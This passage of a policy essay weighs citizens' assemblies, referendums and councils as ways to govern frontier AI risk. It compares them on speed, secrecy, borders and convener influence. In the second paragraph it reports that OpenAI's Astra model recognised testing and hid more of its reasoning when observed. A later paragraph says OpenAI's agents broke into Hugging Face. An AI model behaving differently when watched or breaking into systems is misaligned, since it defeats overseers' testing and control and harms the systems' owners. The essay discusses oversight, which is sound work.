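A citizens' assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk to accept, since expertise alone can't settle that question. If members accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next 50 frontier model releases, experts could then calculate the risk limit for each release, which would be about 0.02%.

Nobody can yet measure a risk of 0.02%, so a rule for handling uncertainty might be more useful than a numerical limit. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for several weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but it released the model anyway. An assembly could decide in advance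 whether any company may release a model when testers can't determine if it is safe, and its members wouldn't need a computer science degree to do so.

Panels of lay people are poorly suited to diagnosing incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, someone had to find out quickly what they were doing and how to stop them. A panel would have needed weeks to learn enough to help, and telling its members exactly how the attack worked might have helped others to copy it.

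Lay people could still decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency. When the White House temporarily banned two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had no law designed for this. An assembly could have recommended when officials may suspend a model, for how long, and who must approve an extension. Officials could then act within hours, but inside limits the public had helped set.

Afterwards, a panel could review whether the company and the officials had kept to those limits. Juries already do similar work when they decide whether a surgeon or a driver took reasonable care. They listen to experts who disagree, and they aren't expected to be experts themselves. A review would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, so it is useful mainly for incidents that people survive and can learn from.

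### Speed, secrecy, borders and the convener

The proposals fail in different places. The table assumes that each one works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Time to a decision | Access to company secrets | Whom it could bind | How the convener could steer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National assembly | Months, plus time to pass a law | Only if the law grants it | Companies operating in that country | Parliament picks the topic, or never calls an assembly |
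| Referendum | Often a year or more | None | The place that votes | Whoever writes the question can favour an answer |
| Frazier's council | A few months, for rules lasting two years | Indirect, through CAISI's tests | Companies that want federal contracts | Officials and industry experts write the course |
| Landemore's tiers | Months for a draft, years for the assemblies | None | Nobody, legally | Companies' own models summarise the answers |
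| Citizens' Track | Depends on the UN's timetable | None | Nobody, legally | Governments choose what to hear |

None of these mechanisms could assess each new model before its release. They could all be more effective by setting rules for future models, which is another reason to ask assemblies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A permanent body would save the months organisers spend recruiting members. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing assembly on AI and society in Britain.

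A citizens' assembly could work with secret evidence, as American grand juries do. These juries, made up of 16 to 23 ordinary citizens in federal cases, decide whether to bring criminal charges. Evaluators inside AI companies could brief an assembly under similar secrecy rules. Members would need to know that a model could help someone build a weapon, but not how. Companies have little reason to allow these briefings voluntarily, so a law would have to require them.

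National borders limit every mechanism, though less in countries with more computing capacity. According to figures in The Korea Times, an American law that covered all the computing capacity in the United States would reach three-quarters of the world's total, so Americans could bind most of the industry through their own institutions if Congress agreed. A joint agreement with China would reach nine-tenths. A British or Irish citizens' assembly would mostly influence what its own government argued for abroad. The people with the most to gain from a global mechanism therefore live in the countries least able to create one.

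Conveners can steer even a binding process. Suppose companies were comfortable with four of ten candidate constitutions. If Frazier's council chose three of the ten at random, the three would include at least one of those four five times out of six, and a company needs only one. Careful members would do better than chance, but they would depend on a course written partly by industry experts. Letting critics of the industry write half of that course would help.

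A more thorough solution takes the choice of topic away from the people in power. The German-speaking community of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and no frontier AI company, has done this since 2019. Its permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, chooses subjects and calls citizens' assemblies on them. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any it rejects.
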